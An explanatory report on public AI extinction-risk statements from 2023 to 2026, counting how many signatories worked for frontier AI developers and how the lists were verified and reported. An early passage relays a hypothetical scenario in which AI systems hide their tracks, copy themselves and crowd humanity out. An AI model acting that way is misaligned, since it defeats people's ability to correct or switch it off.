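# Who signs AI extinction-risk statements, and how many of them work for AI developers

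## What the statements are and how to count who signed them

An extinction-risk statement is a public text in which named or verified people warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or an irreversible loss of control, or ask for measures to prevent either. Six well-known ones appeared between March 2023 and July 2026. Scientists, company executives and public figures have signed them. Some signatories are outside critics, others build AI for a living, and a few run the companies that make the most powerful systems.

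A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta or xAI, that trains the most capable general AI models. This follows ordinary policy usage. In *SB 53* (2025), for example, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described frontier models as the largest and most powerful AI systems.

### The worry about extinction

The worry starts with the AI companies' stated goal of building superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms every human at nearly every mental task. Many of them want to build it within about a decade, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Engineers train such a system rather than writing out its behaviour by hand, and then test it only in situations that somebody thought to include. The system could therefore pass every test and still pursue something its makers never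 intended.

Speed makes this harder to fix. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the results. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), reprints a commentary in which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit, imagines where that might lead. In his scenario, AI systems hide their tracks, copy themselves, raise their own intelligence and eventually run automated factories that build more factories, until machines with little regard for instructions have crowded humanity out. A system could do this without hating people, if its activities leave no room for them and they can no longer correct it or switch it off.

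Misuse is a separate danger. A person with a capable enough model might make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. Several of the statements cover both kinds of risk. Even people worried about these risks disagree about how likely they are. Soares says experts are split between those who put the chance that AI destroys civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and those who put it above 90 per cent, but he cites no survey.

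### Why people sign in public

A list of signatories shows outsiders that people with relevant knowledge are worried. It also shows this to the worried people themselves. The Center for AI Safety, the non-profit behind the *Statement on AI Risk*, explained that experts can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many share them.

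A belief is common knowledge in a group when everyone holds it, knows that the others hold it, and knows that the others know this too. Suppose a hundred researchers are each privately uneasy but assume they are nearly alone. None of them speaks, and each takes the others' silence as confirmation. A public list corrects the assumption, because everyone who signs can see the other names. The Future of Life Institute, also a non-profit, gave the same purpose for its 2025 statement in almost the same words. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the start-up Thinking Machines, said in his comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he signed partly because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may become necessary.

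This purpose favours short and rather vague texts, since every added claim loses signatures. thezvi defended the July 2026 wording as going about as far as it could without losing important names. Soares complained that the phrase "address emerging risks" lets a casual reader think of today's security incidents while a signatory thinks of human extinction. Both are probably right, so a signature is evidence of agreement with the printed words and little else. It is not evidence of agreement with the organiser's other opinions. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), for example, include a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views.

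### The six statements

The texts differ in how directly they mention extinction. Only the Center for AI Safety put it in the sentence that people signed. The Future of Life Institute mentioned it in 2025 in an introductory paragraph above the demand. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) lists among the risks a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) warns of "loss of control of our civilization", and the July 2026 signatories wrote of systems beyond human control.

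The September 2024 statement fits the definition least well. Current and former employees of AI companies issued it in support of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The passages in Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) concern biological weapons and cyberattacks and don't mention extinction. The statement belongs with the others because its signatories asked for legal safeguards against severe harm from the most powerful models, and because many of them worked for the companies the bill would have regulated.

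| Date | Statement | Organiser | Demand | Signatories (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March 2023 | Pause Giant AI Experiments | Future of Life Institute | Pause training of models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | 31,800 |
| 30 May 2023 | Statement on AI Risk | Center for AI Safety | Make extinction risk a global priority | 690 |
| 4 June 2024 | A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Current and former employees of frontier developers | Let staff voice risk concerns without retaliation | 13 |
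| 9 September 2024 | Employee statement on SB 1047 | Current and former employees of AI companies | Enact the California bill | 113 to 120 |
| 22 October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until it is safe and has public support | 134,000 |
| 28 July 2026 | Pacing the Frontier | Employees of frontier developers | US support for tools to slow AI development | 1,300 |

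The Future of Life Institute dates its superintelligence statement to 22 September 2025, but the press reported the launch a month later, as in Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The table uses the later date.

The totals depend on when they were counted, because people keep signing after the launch. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban* reported that more than 800 public figures had signed the superintelligence statement when it appeared. A later copy of the Future of Life Institute page has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō, and the institute's latest figure is 134,015. *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 five days later, according to Willison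 (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*. The figure of 690 for the extinction statement is a hand count of the October 2024 list.

Ranking the six statements by number of signatories would also mostly reflect who was allowed to sign. Anyone can sign the two Future of Life Institute statements. The Center for AI Safety gathered signatures from experts and public figures and checked them by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). The other three statements came from people inside the industry.

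### Counting rules

The figure of most interest is the share of a statement's signatories who worked for a frontier developer, or held office in one, when they signed. It is easy to confuse with the share of a company's staff who signed. Anthropic employees made up a little under half of the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier*, but by Andrew Trask's tally, which thezvi reprinted, they were only about 10 per cent of the people who list Anthropic as their employer on LinkedIn.

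Overlap is also uninformative for some lists. On a statement for developers' employees, it will be close to 100 per cent by design. On a mass petition, it will be close to zero however many insiders sign. Fifteen Anthropic employees are about 2 per cent of 690 names, but about 0.01 per cent of 134,000. For mass petitions, the number of insiders is more useful than the percentage.

Even a plain number depends on whom one counts. The rules below apply to all six statements.

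- Affiliation at signing means the employer or post printed beside the name, and it decides the count even if the person has since moved. Organisers seldom update it. A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* still has Ilya Sutskever, Mira Murati and Schulman at OpenAI. It also has Anca Dragan and Dawn Song as Berkeley professors, whereas both appear on the July 2026 list as vice-presidents, Dragan at Google and Song at Meta.
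- A person with two posts counts once, as a developer's employee if either post is with a frontier developer.
- Board members count, since they hold office in the company. Advisers and consultants count only where the list itself gives the developer as their affiliation, as it does for Ben Buchanan, "Consultant, Anthropic", in the copy of the July 2026 names that a user of the code-sharing site GitHub saved as akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*.
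- Google staff outside Google DeepMind get a line of their own. So do employees of Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, and of its subsidiaries.
- Retired and former staff stay out of the overlap. Rob Pike, whose entry on the extinction statement reads "Distinguished Engineer (retired)" at Google, does not count, and neither does Geoffrey Hinton, who used to work there.
- Anonymous signatories count where the organisers vouch for them and print an employer.

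Some of these are judgement calls, and the lists do not always give enough detail to settle them. The Google rule cannbe applied to the July 2026 statement. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist, is listed under Google DeepMind in 2023 but only under Google in 2026, as are many of her colleagues, alongside people from Google Cloud and other parts of the company. That statement therefore only allows a count for Google as a whole. The same list includes employees of Thinking Machines and other small firms that call themselves frontier companies and may or may not meet the definition. There are few of them, since the four largest employers account for all but 18 of the 1,134 names in akrolsmir's copy.

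Anonymity matters more because 267 of those 1,134 signatories withheld their names, as did six of the 13 who signed in June 2024. Readers cannot check who they are and have to trust the organisers. thezvi reported that an OpenAI employee well known online as "roon" said he had signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his real name and the organisers chose to display his pseudonym. This is slight evidence that the organisers know the signatories' identities.

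The totals for the extinction statement depend on the counting rules. Thirteen people on the Center for AI Safety list give Anthropic as their only employer. Two professors, Samuel Bowman of New York University and Roger Grosse of the University of Toronto, name Anthropic as a second affiliation. Counting them as employees rather than academics raises Anthropic's total from 13 to 15. Counting Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora and sat on OpenAI's board, raises OpenAI's from 29 to 30. The rules above count all three. These choices don't change the general picture much. The treatment of Google matters more, because about twenty signatories worked for Google outside DeepMind, and including them makes the industry share noticeably larger.

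### Employees, chief executives and companies

News reports often run together three kinds of support: an employee's signature, a chief executive's signature and a company's endorsement.

An employee normally signs in a personal capacity, without committing the employer, which may hold the opposite view. OpenAI opposed SB 1047 while some of its staff signed in favour of it. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies opposing the bill. Staff may also sign when their leaders do not. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety noted that no leaders from Meta had signed the extinction statement, but the list includes a research scientist at Meta AI and a marketing director at Meta.

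A chief executive's signature is harder to classify. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the extinction statement with their titles beside their names. They signed as individuals, without binding their boards or announcing company policy, and none of the companies is a signatory. People still reasonably read more into their signatures than into an engineer's, because a chief executive can change what the company does.

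A company endorses a statement when it supports it in its own name. Anthropic did so in July 2026, writing that it supported the petition "signed by our CEO, several co-founders, and senior staff", and OpenAI published its own supportive statement. The petition was formally a statement by employees, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, is not among the seven OpenAI signatories whom thezvi singled out as key figures.

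Companies can also sign letters directly. Four days before *Pacing the Frontier* appeared, Microsoft led a letter supporting open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run. Willison noted that the 235 signatories were companies, that OpenAI was added late, and that Anthropic was not among them.

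## The extinction statement of May 2023

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), based in San Francisco, published a signed statement of 22 words. The signatories agreed that reducing the "risk of extinction from AI" should be a "global priority", like dealing with pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers to society as a whole.

CAIS timed the release to coincide with a meeting of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council in Sweden, where politicians and technology executives expected to discuss AI regulation, according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). Roose's *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reports that earlier that month Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who ran leading AI companies, had met President Biden and Vice President Harris. Altman then told a Senate hearing that the risks of advanced AI were serious enough for the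 government to intervene.

### Why CAIS kept it to one sentence

Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who share a general worry about powerful AI but disagree about which dangers matter and what to do about them. He did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that would dilute the message. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, reported another reason for keeping the statement short: people may object to small details in a longer text, and the main point then gets lost.

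Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's pause letter had attracted few signatures from the leading AI companies, and Altman had complained that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". The CAIS statement has even less nuance, as Meyer pointed out, but it doesn't ask anybody to pause. Meyer suspected that Altman and Amodei liked it because it makes their technology sound powerful and leaves their companies free to do as they like. He offered no evidence about their motives, but he was right that the text commits no company to anything. Hendrycks said he hoped the statement would inspire more thought about policies that could reduce the risks.

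The comparisons to pandemics and nuclear war were also deliberate. In the Center for AI Safety's press release, Hendrycks cited pandemics as a danger that the public ignored until it arrived, and nuclear war as one that countries have reduced by cooperating. The statement doesn't mention climate change, although several signatories work on it. One of them, the environmentalist Bill McKibben, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years ago and hoped it would act in time on AI.

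DW noted that the statement doesn't specify what the risks are, how severe they are, how to reduce them or who should do it. Someone who puts the chance of extinction this century at 1 per cent can sign it, as can someone who expects extinction within ten years. "Global priority" is also vague, since signatories don't have to say what should get less attention as a result.

Shortly before the release, CAIS had circulated a more concrete account, which summarised the views of Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. He described four ways in which a highly capable system might come to act against human interests. A malicious person might misuse it, or its goal might be badly specified. It might also adopt intermediate goals of its own to reach the goal it was given, and do great damage on the way. Finally, competition between AI systems might favour the more selfish ones, as natural selection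 does among animals. Bengio signed the statement, but signing it did not commit anyone else to his account.

Bruce Schneier, a security expert who lectures at the Harvard Kennedy School, signed the statement but does not think AI poses a risk of human extinction. The headlines surprised him, and he wrote a correction, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. He had taken the statement to mean that AI, like pandemics and nuclear war, is a risk worth taking seriously without panicking. His reading is understandable, because plenty of people worry about pandemics and nuclear war without expecting either to kill everyone. But the statement presupposes a "risk of extinction from AI". Nobody knows how many other signatories read it his way, so the number of signatures is an upper limit on the number of people who meant to warn of extinction.

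### How CAIS found and checked the signatories

CAIS first showed the statement to a few well-known AI experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers. According to Roose, the statement then reached several large AI companies, where some employees signed it. Hendrycks called the result a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. He thought even people in AI wrongly believed there were only "a handful of doomers". ABC's *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI* also reported that CAIS had persuaded major industry figures to go public.

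A text that spreads this way reaches some places and misses others. On the October 2024 copy of the list, fifteen people give their affiliation as the University of Toronto, where Hinton taught, as many as give Anthropic. Carnegie Mellon University, which has one of the world's largest AI faculties, has three signatories, one of whom teaches business ethics. It seems more likely that somebody at Toronto passed the statement around than that opinion at the two universities differs. Likewise, many signatures from one company may mean that its staff were unusually worried, or just that a colleague sent them the link.

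People could also sign through a form on the website. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) asked for a full name, work email address, title and affiliation, and included a checkbox labeled "I am an AI scientist". It then emailed the work address, and the signature became valid when the person confirmed it. This check makes the affiliations more reliable than those on an ordinary petition, where people can enter anything. It also required Google or OpenAI employees who used the form to confirm their signatures from an account run by their employer. CAIS verified other signatories through personal contact.

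Confirming an address did not guarantee a place on the list. In an online discussion after the release, someone who was helping the organisers said that CAIS published only names above a certain bar, to give the statement more authority. The helper did not say where the bar was, but the printed titles give a fair idea. Most of the people from outside the companies are professors, founders, executives, officials or heads of organisations, and nobody is listed as a doctoral student. Three people from Google DeepMind, however, are listed as software engineers. The bar therefore seems to have been lower for employees of AI companies than for people at universities, which raises the companies' share of the list. Only CAIS could work out how much smaller that share would be if every student who signed were listed.

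Verifying signatures took time because some people overlooked the confirmation message until CAIS made it more noticeable, and some submissions seemed fake and needed further checking. In the first days, people complained that acquaintances who had signed were not yet listed. Early copies of the list therefore undercount the early signatories.

CAIS labels nearly everyone either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures", probably based on what signatories ticked when they signed. Altman is listed under "Other Notable Figures", as is Joseph Sifakis, a computer scientist with a Turing Award, the field's highest honour. A director of marketing science at Meta is listed under "AI Scientists". The labels are good enough for rough totals but not for classifying individuals.

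### How many signatories worked for AI companies

The fullest stored copy of the list dates from October 2024 and shows 689 names. It ends in a "Show More" button, so CAIS may have published others, and the figures here cover only the names shown. An archived copy from 31 May 2023, the day after the release, shows 376 names and ends in the same way. That copy is hosted on a third party's website, so its figures are a little less reliable. For both columns of the table, names were counted one by one under the rules set out earlier.

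| Employer at signing | 31 May 2023 | October 2024 | Share in October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 33 | 64 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI, including one board member | 16 | 30 | 4.4% |
| Anthropic | 10 | 15 | 2.2% |
| xAI | 0 | 2 | 0.3% |
| Meta | 0 | 2 | 0.3% |
| **All frontier developers** | **59** | **113** | **16.4%** |
| Google outside DeepMind | 5 | 21 | 3.0% |
| Microsoft, including its subsidiary Nuance | 2 | 7 | 1.0% |
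| Everyone else | 310 | 548 | 79.5% |
| **Total** | **376** | **689** | **100%** |

About one signatory in six (113 people) worked for a frontier developer or sat on its board. Other definitions change this share only modestly. Six of the 113 also listed another post, usually a professorship, and leaving them out lowers the share to 15.5 per cent. Adding the rest of Google raises it to 19.4 per cent, and adding Microsoft as well raises it to 20.5 per cent. The Chinese companies ByteDance and SenseTime have one signatory each, too few to change the share noticeably.

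The share of signatories who worked for AI developers hardly changed as the list grew. It was 15.7 per cent on the day after the release and 16.4 per cent in October 2024, when the list was more than 80 per cent longer. At least 54 more of the companies' employees appeared on the list after the launch, so CAIS had not lined them all up for it. Two of the 54 were co-founders of xAI, which Elon Musk announced only in July 2023.

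Google had by far the most signatories of any company, with 85 including DeepMind. OpenAI had barely a third as many, although Altman received most of the attention. The split between DeepMind and the rest of Google is unclear, because Google had merged its Brain research group with DeepMind only a few weeks earlier and some people may have given their old affiliation.

These totals do not show which company's staff were most worried. Anthropic was a small start-up in 2023, so its 15 signatories were probably a larger share of its staff than DeepMind's 64 were of DeepMind's.

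### What the company signatories did

The next table sorts the 113 people from frontier developers by the titles CAIS printed beside their names. The first row includes Daniela Amodei, listed as Anthropic's president.

| Role | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic | xAI | Meta | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, presidents and co-founders | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| Other executives and board members | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
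| Researchers with "alignment" in their title | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Other researchers and engineers | 54 | 16 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 80 |
| Policy, governance and responsibility | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Product, commercial and programme staff | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Nearly three-quarters were researchers and engineers below top management. Only three had a title that mentioned alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their makers intend: Jan Leike at OpenAI, and Rohin Shah and Geoffrey Irving at Google DeepMind.

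Three is too low a count of safety researchers. Fourteen of the 30 OpenAI signatories are listed only as "Member of Technical Staff", a title that doesn't show what they work on. Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, is listed as a research engineer at DeepMind, and Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, is listed as a research scientist. An accurate count would require checking each person's publications or job history.

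However, some signatories worked on increasing or selling the capabilities that the statement warns about, rather than on safety. Nicholas Joseph led Anthropic's pretraining team, which runs the long first stage of training in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Mark Chen was OpenAI's head of frontiers research. A director of product management at DeepMind also signed, as did a member of OpenAI's "Go To Market" staff, whose job was to help sell the product.

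The mix of signatories also differs by company. Six of Anthropic's 15 signatories were its chief executive, its president or co-founders, compared with two of DeepMind's 64, most of whom were working researchers. DeepMind was much larger and older, which accounts for some of the difference.

### The other four-fifths

Universities and research institutes account for about 386 of the 689 names, or 56 per cent, excluding professors who also worked for a developer. CAIS labels 162 of these academics AI scientists, compared with 113 signatories from frontier developers. These 162 are the relevant group for technical opinion from people who do not earn a developer's salary. However, the list gives only their main posts, so it would not show a consultancy or research grant from a developer.

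The remaining 224 or so academics work in other fields. About 25 have philosophy in their titles and about 18 are physicists or astronomers. There are also lawyers, doctors, economists, psychologists and a professor of art. The Center for AI Safety presented this variety as a "historic coalition" in its press release. The variety shows that the worry had spread well beyond computer science, but it adds little to the evidence that the worry is correct. An astronomer has no special knowledge of whether engineers can control an advanced AI system, though some of the others know about related problems, such as how governments have handled nuclear weapons or epidemics.

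About 73 signatories worked for other companies, some of which build AI on a smaller scale or in narrower fields. Mustafa Suleyman signed as chief executive of Inflection AI and Emad Mostaque as chief executive of Stability AI, and two signatories worked for IBM. Others worked for firms with no obvious stake in the matter, including a bank and a maker of electric scooters.

Another 67 or so worked for non-profits, foundations, professional bodies and international organisations. They include the best-known campaigners on AI risk, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. They also include five people from Open Philanthropy and three from Longview Philanthropy, both of which are funders.

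Only 13 were current or former officials, and eight of those had left office. The most senior were a former president of Estonia and a former prime minister of Nepal. Ted Lieu, a member of the US House of Representatives, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's digital minister, were still in office. The remaining nine signatories were writers, journalists and entertainers, including the musician Grimes. A few people could fit into more than one group, so the totals may be off by a handful.

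### The order of the names and the headlines

CAIS evidently puts the names it considers most impressive at the top of the list, and many of those belong to company leaders. The list is not in order of name or date. Bill Gates and Ted Lieu are missing from the copy of 31 May 2023 but are seventh and eighth in later copies.

A January 2026 copy of the Center for AI Safety's page shows 50 names. Twenty are of people from AI companies: five each from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two each from Anthropic, Microsoft, xAI and the rest of Google, and one each from Inflection and Stability. People from these companies make up 40 per cent of the names shown but about 21 per cent of the full list. Eighteen of the 20 are founders or executives. Almost all of the many DeepMind researchers who signed appear further down the full list. The order was similar at the launch, when people from AI companies held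 five of the first ten places and 19 of the first 50.

Most of the press described the statement in terms of those top names. The New York Times headline attributed the warning to "industry leaders", and Roose described the signatories as more than 350 "executives, researchers and engineers working in A.I." This was wrong, because the next day's copy of the list includes philosophers, climate scientists and the musician Grimes, and only 66 of its 376 signatories are from a frontier developer, Google or Microsoft. DW put "top AI executives" in its headline and named signatories in the order they were listed, from Hinton and Bengio to Hassabis and Altman, whom it called "next in line". The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) carried a photograph of Altman. Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning might be more of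 the same* attributed the statement to large technology companies, and ABC wrote that the world's biggest creators of AI were "screaming in unison".

The order of the names probably contributed to this. The press release from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) opened with Hinton, Bengio and the heads of the companies, and its list of notable signatories began with the chief executives. But reporters would most likely have led with Altman wherever CAIS had listed him, because a chief executive's warning about his own product is more newsworthy than a professor's. As a result, many readers took the statement for an industry warning, and some suspected a marketing exercise, although about four in five signatories worked outside the industry.

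### Who stayed away, and the first reactions

The most prominent absentee was Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Meta. He had shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, the other two "godfathers" of modern AI, who both signed. LeCun had publicly dismissed fears of extinction, so his absence was no surprise. The October 2024 copy lists only two people at Meta, the research scientist and the marketing director already mentioned.

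CIO Dive reported that nobody from Amazon or Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, had signed at the launch. The October 2024 copy still has nobody from either company, or from Apple or the chip maker Nvidia. Sundar Pichai of Google, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not sign, although people who worked under each of them did. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president at the time, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, did not sign either.

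A missing signature is weaker evidence than a signature, because nobody has published a list of the people CAIS asked. Andrew Ng, a leading AI researcher who thought talk of extinction distracted from present problems, presumably chose not to sign. Elon Musk did not sign either, but he had warned about AI for years and had signed the pause letter, so he is unlikely to have objected to the statement. He may not have been asked, or may not have got round to signing.

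The first reactions were mostly about what the statement left out. The linguist Emily Bender wrote that people should worry about the real harms companies were doing in the name of AI rather than about Skynet, the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. Meyer was sceptical about extinction and more afraid that AI would damage society gradually, as he thought social media had. He also warned that a moral panic would lead to bad policy. Kriti Sharma, an executive at Thomson Reuters and founder of the organisation AI for Good, thought the signatories were right to recognise the risks but wanted equal attention for the benefits, such as easier access to legal help and health care. The Center for AI Safety had tried to answer Bender's complaint in advance by saying in its press release that it was crucial to address the harms people were already suffering. Hendrycks added that, while dealing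 with the immediate risks, industry and governments also needed to confront the threat that future systems could pose to human existence. The statement doesn't rule out doing both, but it doesn't mention present harms, so Bender and Meyer were right about what it emphasised.

### The list since 2023

By March 2026 the Center for AI Safety had given the statement its own website, with sections for press coverage and for visitors who want to take action. The statement's wording was the same, and the names at the top appeared in the same order and with the same titles as in October 2024. An August 2026 copy of the press release still includes the remark that leaders from Meta have not signed.

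Of the 376 people on the 31 May 2023 copy of the list, all but one are also on the October 2024 copy. The exception is Des Browne, a member of the British House of Lords. CAIS gives no reason for his absence. He may have asked to leave, or CAIS may have lost his entry when it rearranged the page. Schneier was still listed, although he had said within days of signing that he did not believe in the risk of extinction.

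## Two calls to stop, 2023 and 2025

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has published two texts calling for limits on AI companies' work, unlike the extinction statement, which leaders of some of those companies signed. In March 2023 FLI asked for a pause in training the strongest models, and in October 2025 it asked for a ban on building superintelligence. Both texts attracted far more signatures than the extinction statement, but far fewer from people at AI companies.

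### What the pause letter asked for

In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI company to immediately pause training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which OpenAI had released that month, for at least six months. The institute wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer. If the companies could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, the companies and outside experts were to write shared safety rules strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Other AI research could continue.

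FLI supported the demand by quoting OpenAI, which had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their computing power grew. FLI wrote that this point had come.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was the weak spot. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained that its meaning was unclear, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The Future of Life Institute later suggested measuring power by the amount of computation used in a training run and setting a threshold. That would have been workable, but the signed text did not include it.

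FLI's staff wrote the letter after consulting the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of several non-profits. The other signatories first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

### The signatures and the false names

FLI dates the letter to 22 March, but most of the press covered it a week later. The Decoder counted 1,125 signatories at that point, and Reuters reported more than 1,800 on 31 March. *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that the total passed 50,000 within two months, but FLI's page now shows 31,810.

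FLI probably received many signatures that it never published. In the first days it kept collecting names but stopped displaying new ones so that it could catch up on checking them. In an FAQ dated 31 March, it claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed. The public list then had only about 1,800 names in total, although FLI may have updated the FAQ later.

The checks were necessary because pranksters had signed for other people. Gorrell reported in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that Sam Altman and Bill Gates appeared near the top of the list before the press embargo ended. Anthony Aguirre of FLI told him that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name then reappeared, along with that of the rapper Ja Rule. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'...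 Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* cited a Guardian report that the false names included China's president, Xi Jinping, and Meta's Yann LeCun, who publicly rejected the letter.

FLI blamed the fake signatures on people who had shared the embargoed letter on social media before it was ready. But the sign-up form also made pranks easy. In *FLI open letter pause giant AI experiments*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, users complained that FLI published names first and deleted the fakes when somebody noticed them. One user, who had helped run an earlier petition, said he and a colleague had read every name before adding it.

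The Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it had directly verified the names near the top. Employers listed further down are less reliable than those on the extinction statement. FLI has since become stricter and now says it confirms every published signature by email, filters out spam and duplicates, and has a staff member review each entry. It marks a signature as "verified" only if it has been in direct contact with the person or can link to a public declaration.

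### Who signed in 2023

Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak received most of the attention. Other signatories included Bengio, Russell, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the politician Andrew Yang and Gary Marcus, a critic of language models. A few signatories, including Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, ran smaller AI companies.

Very few signatories worked for a frontier developer. Among the first 1,125 names, The Decoder found three researchers from DeepMind (about 0.3 per cent), one developer from Google and nobody from OpenAI. One of the three DeepMind researchers, Victoria Krakovna, also co-founded FLI. She is 18th in *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a copy of the early names, so FLI probably checked her signature directly. On 30 March Fortune (2023) still found nobody from OpenAI, although FLI had not finished vetting new signatures.

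Some employees may have agreed with the letter but kept quiet. Geoffrey Hinton was still at Google that March, and Meyer wrote after Hinton left that he had held back from criticising any company while Google employed him. Nobody knows how many others did the same, so the number of company employees who signed is a poor guide to how many wanted a pause.

### Why the early signatories signed

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked early signatories in April and May 2023 why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred whose addresses were public, as well as nearly all the early signatories at MIT, who seemed more likely to reply. They sent 143 emails and received 37 responses. They interviewed 21 people, and others filled in questionnaires.

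Almost none of those who responded had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought FLI had made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, but he expected the letter to have an impact because famous people had signed it.

They signed anyway because they all thought companies were developing AI too fast. Some wanted to make it easier for the companies to slow down. Peter Reiner, who studies neuroethics at the University of British Columbia, said the letter gave cautious companies "some cover", and he believed they had slowed down. (Two and a half years later, The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had made no difference to the industry's pace.) Others hoped to get regulators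 to act, and nearly everyone wanted the public to pay attention.

Most interviewees mentioned job losses, and many talked about misinformation, fraud or the concentration of power in a few companies. Struckman and Kupiec report that a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcome in the letter and that only "a few" shared its focus on existential risk. They give no exact number, and their questionnaires did not ask about extinction directly. Vardi told them that "doomsday is not upon us". James Koppel, a software specialist, is the only participant they name as worrying most about extinction. He argued that even a 1 per cent chance of wiping out humanity would be reason enough not to build such systems.

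Reuters reported that early critics of the letter accused FLI of putting imagined catastrophes ahead of present harms, such as racist or sexist bias in AI systems. They were right about the letter's emphasis, but many of the people who signed it were themselves more worried about present harms.

The study is useful but weak evidence. Struckman and Kupiec wrote it for an MIT class, nobody peer-reviewed it, and they acknowledge a very small sample and "unabashed sampling bias". People at MIT were more likely than other signatories to receive an email. Signatories with reservations may also have been more likely to reply, since those who simply agreed with the letter had less to add. At least one person quoted, a retired Microsoft vice-president, had not signed. The participants they name are mostly academics, so the study offers little evidence about why anybody at DeepMind signed. It does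 show that a sizeable group of early signatories had reasons for signing other than extinction, but not what share of all the signatories they were.

### Elon Musk as signatory and competitor

Musk signed a letter asking AI developers to stop, then began competing with them within months. Meyer (2023) reported on 18 April that Musk planned to build an AI system called TruthGPT. Fortune (2023) reported that by July he had launched xAI, which he said was meant to "understand the universe" and prevent human extinction.

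People suspected a commercial motive even before xAI existed. Max Tegmark, FLI's president, called the idea that Musk was trying to slow down the competition "quite hilarious". He told Reuters that Musk had no part in drafting the letter and that it was not about one company. But the Musk Foundation was a major donor to FLI.

FLI also argued that six months was too short for anyone to catch up with the leaders. That is a reasonable reply about an established company some distance behind, but a weaker one about a newcomer. The proposed pause covered only models more powerful than GPT-4, so a company starting from nothing could have spent it hiring researchers, buying chips and training models up to that level, while OpenAI was not allowed to go further.

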